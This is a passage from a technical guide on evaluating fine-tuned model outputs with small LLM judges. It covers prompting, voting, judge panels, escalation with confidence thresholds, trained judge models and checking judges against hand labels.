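| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 96.0% | 85.5% |

In mathematics, eight of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts than with written reasoning. The prompt contains the correct number, so the judge has little to work out, and if it reasons at length it can be misled by the student's working. Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors when it wrote out its reasoning were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong result. On general reasoning, eight of the 13 judges did better with written reasoning.

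Most fine-tuners care about open-ended answers, and the evidence that reasoning helps a model judge them is mixed. The 11 judges tested by Shi and colleagues, all ordinary chat models from 2024 or earlier, scored 71.2% when asked to explain themselves before choosing and 72.3% when not, a difference well within the margin of error. Phi-4-Reasoning did far better than Phi-4 on MT-Bench, which suggests that reasoning helps more when a model has been trained for it. On SummEval, however, it did slightly worse than Phi-4 when compared with human grades.

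A short verdict is a sensible starting point if the prompt contains a reference answer, and a reasoning model is worth trying if it does not. Reasoned verdicts take far longer to generate, so the team should use them only if they agree with its own labels more often than short verdicts do. If the team only wants reasons to read when something looks odd, the judge can write them after the verdict, where they can't change it.

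### Temperature and reading out the verdict

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. Zero is a sensible setting for a judge because the model then always takes the most probable token, and a second run should give the same verdicts. Commey notes that hardware arithmetic and the batching of requests can change an output even at zero, so small differences can remain. Reasoning models are an exception because they do not work properly without some randomness, and Laddha and colleagues ran theirs at 0.6 for this reason.

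A program then has to find the verdict in the text. A careless script that searches for "correct" will also match "incorrect", so it can count rejections as acceptances. The prompt should ask for a fixed format and for verdict words that do not contain each other. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, asks for a brief explanation followed by A, B or C (for a tie) in square brackets. Judges may still choose the tie too rarely, since *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that they under-use such neutral verdicts.

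Here is a prompt for the team with 5,000 customer-service outputs:

> Decide whether a reply to a customer is acceptable. The reference reply is correct.
>
> The reply passes only if it answers the customer's question, agrees with the reference on every price, date and condition, and promises nothing that the reference does not promise. Differences in wording, length or layout do not matter.
>
> Customer's message: {message}
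> Reference reply: {reference}
> Reply to judge: {output}
>
> Write PASS or FAIL on the first line. Give the reason in one sentence on the second line.

The program reads only the first line. If it finds neither word, it should count the output as unreadable and report the total. Dropping these cases silently could bias the result, since they may well be the longest or strangest outputs. A good judge will produce few of them. The top judges in SLMJURY gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama gave one 94% of the time with short verdicts.

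### Asking the same judge several times

Three votes from one judge model are far from independent, so taking the majority helps less than it would if they were. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But votes from the same model are practically identical at temperature zero, and at a higher temperature they vary mostly on close calls. A judge that misapplies the refund policy will do so every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small local judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

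Votes help more if the prompts differ. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used a method called Simulated Annotators. They asked the judge the same question five times, each time with a different set of five examples of how a person had chosen between two answers, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each verdict. On pairs from AlpacaEval, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 61.8% to 68.4%, but raised GPT-4-turbo's only from 72.4% to 73.4%. The baseline was a single prompt without examples, so some of Mistral's gain may come from the examples rather than the voting.

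The average is also useful as a measure of doubt. When Mistral judged with a single prompt, the probability it gave to its own verdict was no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so it didn't help identify errors. With Simulated Annotators, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 63% of comparisons, which is still modest.

### Panels of different models

A panel of different models should make more varied mistakes than one model asked repeatedly. The best-known is PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators), which combined three cheaper models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Verga and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and reported that such panels beat a single large judge across six datasets.

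Later results are less encouraging. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points higher than Phi-4 alone. If the three members had erred independently, the panel would have reached about 97%. Some of that shortfall may be due to the suspected faults in the HellaSwag key, since judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong when the key is wrong.

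Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern with better labels. Nine models from seven developers' families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors coincide and converted this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

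On two of Kohli's three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. On the third they were level. Kohli points out that this doesn't contradict PoLL, because the PoLL comparison was with the average judge, not the best one. A panel therefore reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge when a team doesn't know which is best. A team with 200 hand labels can find a good judge and run it alone, which saves two-thirds of the computation.

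Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made the results worse. Laddha and colleagues had three judges read and criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds, and no group was as accurate after debate as its strongest member. In one set of debates, when the judges disagreed at the start, the others persuaded the correct judge to change its verdict 35% to 40% of the time.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

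The team can accept the small judge's verdict when that judge is confident and send the output to a stronger judge when it is not, instead of using several weak judges on every output. *Cherry-pick Override* traces this idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, in which a machine output a letter only when one candidate was probable enough.

Jung and colleagues use a sample of human verdicts, usually 500, to decide how confident the judge must be. They begin with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and look only at the cases where the judge's confidence exceeds it. They measure how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases and add a safety margin for the size of the sample. If the result is within the level of disagreement they are willing to tolerate, they relax the threshold a little and repeat. When a threshold fails, they keep the last one that passed.

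The guarantee depends on a safety margin. Suppose the team's judge is confident on 120 of the 200 hand-labelled outputs and wrong on 12 of those, or 10%. The true error rate could be higher, so the method sets its limit at the highest true rate that would still produce 12 or fewer errors at least 10% of the time, about 14.5%. The team can claim 85% agreement with people on confident verdicts, but not 90%. With 500 labels and the same proportions (300 confident, 30 wrong), the limit falls to about 12.6%.

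The method ensures with 90% probability that the judge agrees with people at the target rate on the verdicts it is allowed to give. Jung and colleagues checked this with 1,000 random splits of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The method met an 85% target in 91% of runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate, without a margin, met that target in only 54%.

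The chain of judges went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. But the chain judged just 63% of the pairs, because even GPT-4 was not confident enough on the other 37%. People also found the skipped pairs harder to agree on. With a stricter target of 90%, people agreed with each other 90% of the time on the pairs that the chain judged and 82% on those it skipped. A win rate calculated from the confident verdicts alone would therefore describe the easy part of the test set, and people would need to label at least a sample of the rest.

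The guarantee also assumes that the hand-labeled outputs are similar to the test outputs. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when they set the threshold on some models' answers and tested it on other models' answers. This suggests that a team can reuse its labels from one version to the next, although fresh labels are safer after a large change.

Two later papers adjust the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces Simulated Annotators with a learned confidence estimate and meets the target more often. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) shows that confidence is less reliable when the judge picks the best of many answers, so it is wise to judge only pairs or single outputs.

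### When confidence is a poor guide

Escalating to a stronger judge works only if the first judge is unsure when it is wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, with GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. Their main first-stage judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. They also tried open models, but the ones they prompted as judges had at least 27 billion parameters.

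| First-stage evaluator | Sent to GPT-6, RewardBench | Change in accuracy against GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6, JudgeBench | Change in accuracy against GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 25% | +1.3 points | 65% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | +0.3 points | 80% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | +0.2 points | 96% | −0.4 points |
| Skywork 8B (reward model) | 24% | +2.8 points | 66% | −6.7 points |

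The Skywork reward model does not output a confidence level, so Li and colleagues used the gap between its two scores and accepted its verdict when the gap was at least 4. This worked very well on the ordinary preferences in RewardBench. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to work out whether an answer is correct, the reward model was often wrong by a wide margin. The prompted Qwen models were safer but had low confidence in so many verdicts that they saved less. A small judge of 8 or 14 billion parameters might do no better.

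On some tasks, no confidence threshold helps. Li and colleagues asked three judges, including GPT-5.4, whether general answers contained made-up facts, without a source to check against. The judges matched the human labels 54% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet their average confidence was above 90%. When they judged summaries with the source document in the prompt, agreement rose to about 69%. If the team's judge has no reference or source, its high confidence may be very weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

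### What escalation saves

The cost of a run is the small judge's cost for all outputs plus the strong judge's cost for the share it receives. For the team's 5,000 outputs, with the same prompt length and Astra prices as before, the strong judge's part of the bill is:

| Share sent to the strong judge | Verdicts of 300 tokens | Verdicts of 2,000 tokens, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $120 | $460 |
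| 80% | $96 | $368 |
| 45% | $54 | $207 |
| 25% | $30 | $115 |

The small judge adds a dollar or two at hosted prices, or running time on the team's own hardware. GPT-6 Astra may cost about $61 for 5,000 verdicts, based on the $12.18 per 1,000 that Li and colleagues measured at its low reasoning setting.

Escalation is hardly worth the trouble for a single run. With short verdicts, escalating 45% of the outputs saves $66, about the price of the 200 hand labels needed to set the threshold. For 20 checkpoints with reasoned verdicts, escalating the same share cuts the bill from $9,200 to $4,140. The team needs hand labels to check its judge anyway, and it can use the same ones to set the threshold. With so few labels, the safety margin is essential. Li and colleagues estimate that a threshold chosen from about 100 labels has a 45% chance of lowering accuracy by more than two points without a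 margin, and about a 5% chance with one.

Escalation is less attractive to a team that chose a small judge for privacy, because the doubtful outputs still go to a hosted model. The team could instead send them to a larger open model on its own hardware, or to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge first searches the web for evidence, and only the cases that remain uncertain go to human review. For customer service, the search would have to cover the company's own policy documents, because the web is unlikely to show what the company promised.

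## Using a small model trained to judge

A prompted judge relies on skills that a general model learned from training for other tasks. A fine-tuned judge has also been trained on thousands of evaluations. It often performs well on examples like those in its training data, and much of the research since 2023 is about how well it performs on different ones.

### How developers train a judge

Each training example needs an input, such as a prompt with two answers, and a correct verdict. The verdicts can come from people, from a stronger model, or from a program when answers are objectively right or wrong. Developers can also create bad answers on purpose. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, took correct commands to software tools, inserted errors such as an extra argument, and labelled the damaged versions as worse.

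Most developers also want the judge to write out its reasoning. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common training methods. In one, supervised fine-tuning, a stronger "teacher" model judges each example several times. Developers discard the judgments with a wrong verdict and train the small model to reproduce the rest token by token.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the wrong judgments too. Training makes the right judgment more probable relative to the wrong one, with the same loss as for a reward model, log(1 + e^(r_wrong − r_right)). Here r measures how much training has changed the probability of a judgment:

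r = β × log(probability now / probability before training)

Singh and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the right judgment becomes ten times as probable and the wrong one a tenth as probable, the values are 0.23 and −0.23, and the loss falls to 0.49.

With reinforcement learning, the small model learns without a teacher. It writes its own judgments and is rewarded for those with the correct verdict. This takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, so Xu and colleagues trained their FARE judges with a simpler method called rejection sampling. The model judged each example in a batch four times, and the researchers kept one judgment with the correct verdict and trained the model on it before moving to the next batch. This took little enough compute to use on 2.5 million examples.

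All these methods check the verdict but not the reasoning. On a pairwise example, a model that guesses four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one verdict right, so some bad reasoning gets into the training data. A trained judge's reasons therefore deserve as much suspicion as any other model's.

### The main open judges

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges from the first generation, which appeared in 2023 and 2024:

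| Judge | Base model | Source of verdicts | Task it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | GPT-4 | Score two answers side by side |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | Choose between two answers |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat | People | Choose between two answers, or grade one |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat | GPT-4 | Grade one answer |

Later judges handle more tasks. Salesforce's *Accelerating Your Model Evaluation and Fine-tuning with SFR-Judge* describes three judges from 2024, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, that can compare two answers, grade one, or decide whether one meets a given criterion. The team with 5,000 outputs needs a judge for that last task. The main open judges of 2025 include J1, RM-R1, Selene Mini, CompassJudger-2 and FARE.

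*FairJudge* (2026) comes in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several strong models discuss pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and kept about 8,700 discussions that ended in the correct verdict. They then trained Qwen3-14B to write every speaker's part in such a discussion and improved it with reinforcement learning.

### High scores on familiar tests

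Huang and colleagues ran the first four judges on each other's test sets. On its own test, JudgeLM-7B matched the reference verdict 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a GPT-4 version from November 2023. GPT-4 had also supplied those reference verdicts, which probably raised both scores. On PandaLM's test, where people supplied the reference verdicts, PandaLM-7B scored 69.0% and GPT-4 scored 75.8%.

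Prometheus-13B did much worse when the form of the task changed. It was trained to grade single answers, and on its own test its grades correlated at 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two answers from JudgeLM's test, it was right only 24.6% of the time. It reached 54.2% when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades. Anyone who downloads a trained judge should therefore use it in the format it was trained on.

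The judges did even worse on LLMBar, whose adversarial sets pair an answer that does what the prompt asks with one that doesn't but looks better. On the set called Neighbor, JudgeLM-7B picked the right answer 23.1% of the time, the other three judges between 16.5% and 22.4%, and GPT-4 64.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so unless many of the misses were ties, the small judges usually preferred the wrong answer.

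The judges also tended to ignore criteria in the prompt. On three tests for made-up facts, Auto-J scored 53.1% to 63.1% with a prompt written for that purpose and 53.5% to 64.5% with its standard prompt, while GPT-4 scored 72.0% to 84.5%. This tendency may be the most worrying result for a company that wants replies judged by its own rules. On a safety test, however, the special prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the model had not lost all ability to follow instructions.

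### Has the judge become a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that training turned each judge into a task-specific classifier, a model that labels one kind of input and has lost its more general abilities. To support this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a layer that could only produce a label or grade. The third was DeBERTa, a model a twentieth of Vicuna's size that reads text but does not write it.

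| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, label or grade only | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |

DeBERTa did about as well as the much larger models on three of the four tests. The researchers suggest it failed on Auto-J's test because many of the texts were longer than 512 tokens. The three models' verdicts were much closer to each other than to GPT-4's.

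This experiment shows that a small classifier can also score high on such a test, so a high score is no evidence of general skill at judging. It doesn't show that every model with a high score is only a classifier. Models trained on the same labels should give similar verdicts, whatever else they can do. The LLMBar comparison doesn't include the small models before they were trained, so their poor results could come from weak base models rather than from the training.

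Later work suggests that both contributed. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on JudgeLM's data, and it averaged 56.1% on the four adversarial LLMBar sets. JudgeLM-7B, which used the same data but an older base model, averaged 31.1% in Huang and colleagues' test. The better base model removed the strong preference for wrong answers but left the judge only slightly better than guessing.

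Better training data helped as well. VERA trained its judges further on 31,340 human votes from Chatbot Arena, with the strongest corrections for mistakes where a judge's internal activations suggested that its verdict was unreliable. The 8-billion-parameter judge rose to 65.0% and the 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 55.0% to 70.2%, close to GPT-4's average of 73.1%. Ordinary DPO on the same votes reached only 59.6% and 57.1%, so the training method also mattered.

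Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation*, avoided the classifier problem by leaving the final verdict to a general model. Their system, ARJudge, uses a trained 7-billion-parameter model to write criteria for each prompt, compare the answers, and run code to check requirements such as word counts. An untrained copy of the same model then reviews the analysis and gives the verdict. ARJudge scored 72.4% on the Neighbor set, compared with 47.0% for the untrained model alone and 81.0% for GPT-4o. JudgeLM-7B and Prometheus 2 scored 21.3% and 25.4% on the same test.

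Training a model to judge can damage its ability to follow instructions, but not always. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary instructions and answers into their judge's training data. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 74.5%, slightly above the 73.2% of the general model they started from. RISE-Judge, another judge from the same Qwen2.5 family, scored 44.2%.

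### How much the training adds

A trained judge is worth using only if it beats a prompted model of the same size, and many do not. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared their FARE judges with others on several benchmarks. On JudgeBench and When2Call, the second of which tests judgments about the use of software tools, a judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

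| Evaluator | Trained to judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | Yes | 55.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| CompassJudger-7B | Yes | 49.1% | 82.2% | 41.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Yes | 46.9% | 79.6% | 19.9% |
| J1-8B | Yes | 42.0% | 73.4% | not reported |
| Selene Mini 8B | Yes | 21.1% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52.3% | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | No | 84.9% | 93.8% | 75.8% |

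Qwen3-8B, without any judge training, beat every small trained judge except FARE-8B on JudgeBench. FARE-8B judged only 12 more of the 350 pairs correctly, a difference that could be chance. Its 15.5-point lead on When2Call is far more convincing, and its training data included many examples of tool use. Judge training seems to help most on the tasks it covers, while newer general models catch up on other tasks.

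Some reported gains also depend on how the researchers tested the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues report that training raised Qwen2.5-7B's JudgeBench score by about 40 points, from 23.2% to 63.1%. Qian and colleagues measured a gain of about 6 points for the same judge, from 57.7% to 63.4%. Guessing gives 50% when each pair counts once, so the 23.2% probably reflects stricter scoring or unreadable verdicts.

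Qian and colleagues' judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, higher than specialised judges with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show how much of this score came from training. They also found that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) goes further. Based on tests that included Prometheus 2, it concludes that most specialised models are too limited to serve as general judges.

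Training seems to make small judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an inconsistency of 0.245 for the judge M-Prometheus-3B, less than half the 0.530 of its base model. However, the LLMBar results show that a judge can be consistently wrong.

### Judging answers from newer models

Singh and colleagues tested whether a judge trained on the answers of existing models can still judge the answers of later, better ones. They sorted nine general models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and a mostly newer strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each training pair had a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not simply learn to prefer one model's style.

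The researchers trained three base models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, on either weak or strong models' answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two, with GPT-4o as the teacher. As on JudgeBench, a verdict counted only if it was right with the answers shown in both orders.

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The base models, which had not been trained to judge, also did worse on the strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points for both groups, so it probably happened because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, rather than because the training data was old.

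Retraining gives better evidence that old data matters, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges trained from scratch on strong models' answers beat judges trained on weak models' answers by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning alone, and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO, either alone or combined with supervised fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the gains were 1.3 to 4.4 points. The retrained judges were also about as good on weak models' answers as the judges trained on them.

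Updating an old judge with some extra training worked less well than the paper suggests. Singh and colleagues conclude that it removes most of the benefit of starting again, but their raw scores on strong models' answers do not support this:

| Base model (DPO) | Untrained | Old judge | Old judge with extra training | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
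| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The extra training recovered about half of the possible gain for Llama and almost none for the other two. It was also shorter, with one pass through the new data instead of three. Even the outdated trained judges in the table beat the untrained models by a wide margin. But these were models from 2024 and January 2025 working on hard mathematics, and a current model would probably start from a higher score.

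Judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training set. On the math problems, accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points. A team that trains a judge should therefore test it on questions outside the training set, since reusing the training questions will overstate its accuracy. The team can also take advantage of the effect by training the judge on the questions its customers ask most often.

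### A 1.7-billion-parameter judge for one task

Even if a trained judge is a narrow classifier, it may be a good choice for a narrow task. In *More Human, More Efficient* (April 2026), Wang and Lee trained Qwen3-1.7B to grade answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. They wrote 97 questions from its website and had seven small models answer each one, for 679 answers in total. Experts graded every answer twice, scoring it from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness. The judge learned to output only the six scores.

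The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and counts a small difference between ratings as a smaller disagreement than a large one. The trained judge scored 0.577, compared with 0.246 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the prompted OpenAI models, and 0.205 for GPT-5.2.

The judge's score of 0.577 is probably too high. To get more training data, the researchers made altered copies of their examples, for instance by rewording the instructions or changing the order of the question and the answer. They split the data into training and test sets only afterwards, so copies of the same example could have ended up in both. Without the altered copies, the judge scored 0.430 to 0.438, still well above GPT-5 mini. This estimate is safer, although the same questions may still have appeared in both sets.

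The trained judge also had an advantage over GPT-5 mini because it was trained on hundreds of these experts' grades and could learn how strictly they used the scale, while GPT-5 mini had only the written criteria. This matters less in practice, since a team that wants its judge to agree with its own staff would want it to learn how they grade. The study doesn't show whether the judge would grade answers from better models equally well, as the seven models that generated these answers had only 1 to 4 billion parameters.

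### A vendor's claim to beat GPT-5.2

*Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) comes from Together AI, which sells the fine-tuning service it used. The company trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with DPO on 5,407 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, then tested it on 297 other items from the same benchmark. The model's score rose from 57.91% to 62.63%, while GPT-5.2 scored 61.62%.

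Together AI's tuned judge got 186 items right and GPT-5.2 got 183. In the best case for the tuned judge, it was right on three items that GPT-5.2 missed, and the two agreed on all the others. Even then, two equally good judges would produce a result this one-sided a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. So these totals can't show that the tuned judge is better, whatever the individual verdicts were.

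Other details weaken the claim further. Qwen3 235B scored the same 62.63% before tuning and 61.28% after it. The test also counted a verdict as a failure if it changed with the order of the answers. Among items with a clear verdict, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and the untuned Qwen 75%.

The setup itself may have been faulty. The judges averaged only 10% on the Focus items, which make up about a quarter of the benchmark, while Malik and colleagues had measured 80% and 86% on Focus items for two hosted judges. The training was also an odd way to teach judging, because it used pairs of good and bad answers to users' prompts, not good and bad verdicts.

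gpt-oss-120b's own score rose by 14 items, which may be a real improvement. This suggests that tuning can bring an open model to about GPT-5.2's level on a familiar benchmark. But a model with 120 billion parameters is not small, so we can infer little from this result about judges that run on a single graphics card.

### Training a judge or prompting one

Prompting should be tried before training, because it takes almost no effort. Laddha and colleagues got nearly 90% accuracy from 14-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to judge when the prompt contained the correct answer. If a current small model with a good prompt and reference answers agrees well with the team's 200 hand labels, the team has little reason to train a judge.

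The team can test a published judge on the same labels as any other candidate. Before relying on one, the team should check that it applies the criteria it is given, which it could do by adding a rule that many good replies break, such as "fail any reply without an order number", and seeing whether the verdicts change. If they barely change, the judge is unsuitable for enforcing company policy, whatever its benchmark scores. Speed may be an advantage of a trained judge. *FairJudge* reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge handled 1,000 evaluations on one consumer graphics card in 79 seconds in its fast mode and about 17 minutes in its full mode. At those speeds, 5,000 outputs would take about 7 minutes or 84 minutes.

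It makes sense for a team to train its own judge if it has a narrow task with stable rules, expects to evaluate many versions, and finds that prompted judges keep making the same mistakes. The team needs new labels for training, because the 200 it already has must be held out to test the judge fairly. Another 500 would cost $150 at the crowdworker rate used earlier. Qian and colleagues adapted their judge to new subjects with 200 to 500 labelled examples each and gained 1.1 to 3.5 points, but they started with a model already trained to judge. A general model may need more examples, but it may also improve more.

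A strong hosted judge could supply the training verdicts instead. At the prices given earlier, 5,000 verdicts would cost $120 to $460. The small judge would learn the hosted judge's mistakes along with its skill, and the team would have to send its data to the host at least once.

With 200 labels, you can confirm only a fairly large improvement. Suppose the prompted judge agrees with 164 of them (82%), and the trained judge gives a different verdict on 30 outputs. The trained judge would have to be right on at least 21 of those 30, raising its agreement to 176 (88%), before chance became an unlikely explanation for the improvement. If the trained judge gains only two or three percentage points, the prompted judge is the better choice because it needs no upkeep.

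When comparing two versions of a model, a judge trained only on the old version's outputs may detect the old version's typical mistakes better than the new one's. Its specificity would then be lower on the new outputs, and its scores could show an improvement that never happened, as in the earlier example of polished bad answers. The training examples should therefore include outputs from both versions. After a large change to the model under test, the team should label new outputs and retrain the judge from its original base model.

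## Labelling a small sample by hand and checking the evaluator against it

When a judge marks 66% of a model's outputs as acceptable, the true figure could be 60%, and the judge's verdicts alone wouldn't show the error. Labelling some of the same outputs by hand gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the judge, and shows how often the judge errs and in which direction.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

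The team should pick the outputs with a random number generator. If someone picks outputs that look interesting, the sample will have too many unusual ones and its results won't apply to the other 4,800. To compare two versions of a model, the team should draw prompts at random and label both versions' answers to each.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses the sample more selectively. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge's scores agree with other models' scores in each. The subset where this agreement is closest to its value over all outputs is then labelled by hand. This method needed 32.5% fewer labels than plain random sampling to estimate the correlation between judge and people equally well. But it is designed only to estimate that correlation, and it lacks random sampling's guarantee of an unbiased estimate. A team that also wants to know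 the share of acceptable outputs should stay with plain random sampling.

Labellers shouldn't know which version produced an output, because people who spent a month on the new version may want it to win. The team can shuffle the outputs and remove model names. If a difference in style still reveals the new version, people who didn't train it should do the labelling. The team should also hide the judge's verdicts, since a labeller who sees "PASS" may read the reply less critically.

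The team should define its criteria before labelling any outputs. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of human evaluations of generated text, which found that researchers defined the same criterion in different ways or not at all and often gave labellers vague instructions. Studies of judge models have the same problem. On SummEval, people graded the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 using a written definition, but some later studies gave judges a different definition or a scale of 1 to 3. In such a study, the judge and the people may disagree only because their instructions differed. The team should give its labellers the same wording as the judge, try it on 20 outputs outside the sample, and fix whatever proves unclear.

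One person can label all 200 examples, but a second should independently label some of them, perhaps 50. The two compute their agreement before discussing the labels, because discussion would inflate it. They then discuss their differences, and a third person decides any cases they can't resolve. If a discussion produces a new rule, such as "a reply that omits the return deadline fails", the labellers add it to the criteria and recheck the earlier labels it affects. At the crowdworker rate used earlier, these 250 labels cost $75.

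### How often people agree

Agreement between people depends heavily on the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected datasets with several human labels per item. Fleiss's kappa, in the last column, extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters:

| Task | Labellers | Two people agree | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the relation between two words (16 options) | Crowdworkers | 33% | 0.26 |
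| Compare two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 66% | 0.49 |
| Assess emotional support in chatbot replies | Experts | 69% | 0.53 |
| Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 79% | 0.57 |
| Identify the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 86% | 0.74 |

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since the experts who compared conversations agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers who read restaurant reviews. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that agreement between raters in existing benchmarks is often below accepted thresholds. They also found no data on whether raters agree with themselves. A team can easily check this by giving a labeller 20 of the same outputs again a week later.

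Errors in the hand labels make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose two labellers are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs. A perfect judge would match either labeller only 90% of the time. A judge that is right 82% of the time would match either one on 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 75.6% of outputs. Low agreement between labellers is therefore a reason to improve the labelling criteria before blaming the judge.

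### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreement arises because the criteria can be read in more than one way. Suppose a customer asks whether a jacket can be returned, and the reply correctly says yes but leaves out the deadline. A careful labeller may think it reasonable to label this either as answering the question or as not answering it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study its effects in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

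Most labelling tasks force a choice even when more than one label fits, and people and judges may choose differently in those cases. If people tend to choose "pass" and the judge tends to choose "fail", the judge appears to be wrong even though it would accept either label. The choices alone don't show who would have accepted either label. When 60 of 100 people choose "pass", perhaps nobody had doubts, or perhaps 40 of them would also have accepted "fail". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full set of acceptable ratings can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings fit.

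Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using labels that allowed several answers. In an example about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first when the comparison allowed several ratings.

That reversal depends on an assumption, so although the danger is real, its size in this example is partly a guess. The raters had to pick one answer for each comment, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an early version of the analysis, with five judges, Sonnet was the best choice for filtering comments when that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best at 30% or more.

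An easy remedy, suggested by Guerdan and colleagues, is to give raters a third option, such as "maybe", and tell them to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with complete instructions was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without them. The judge should get the same option.

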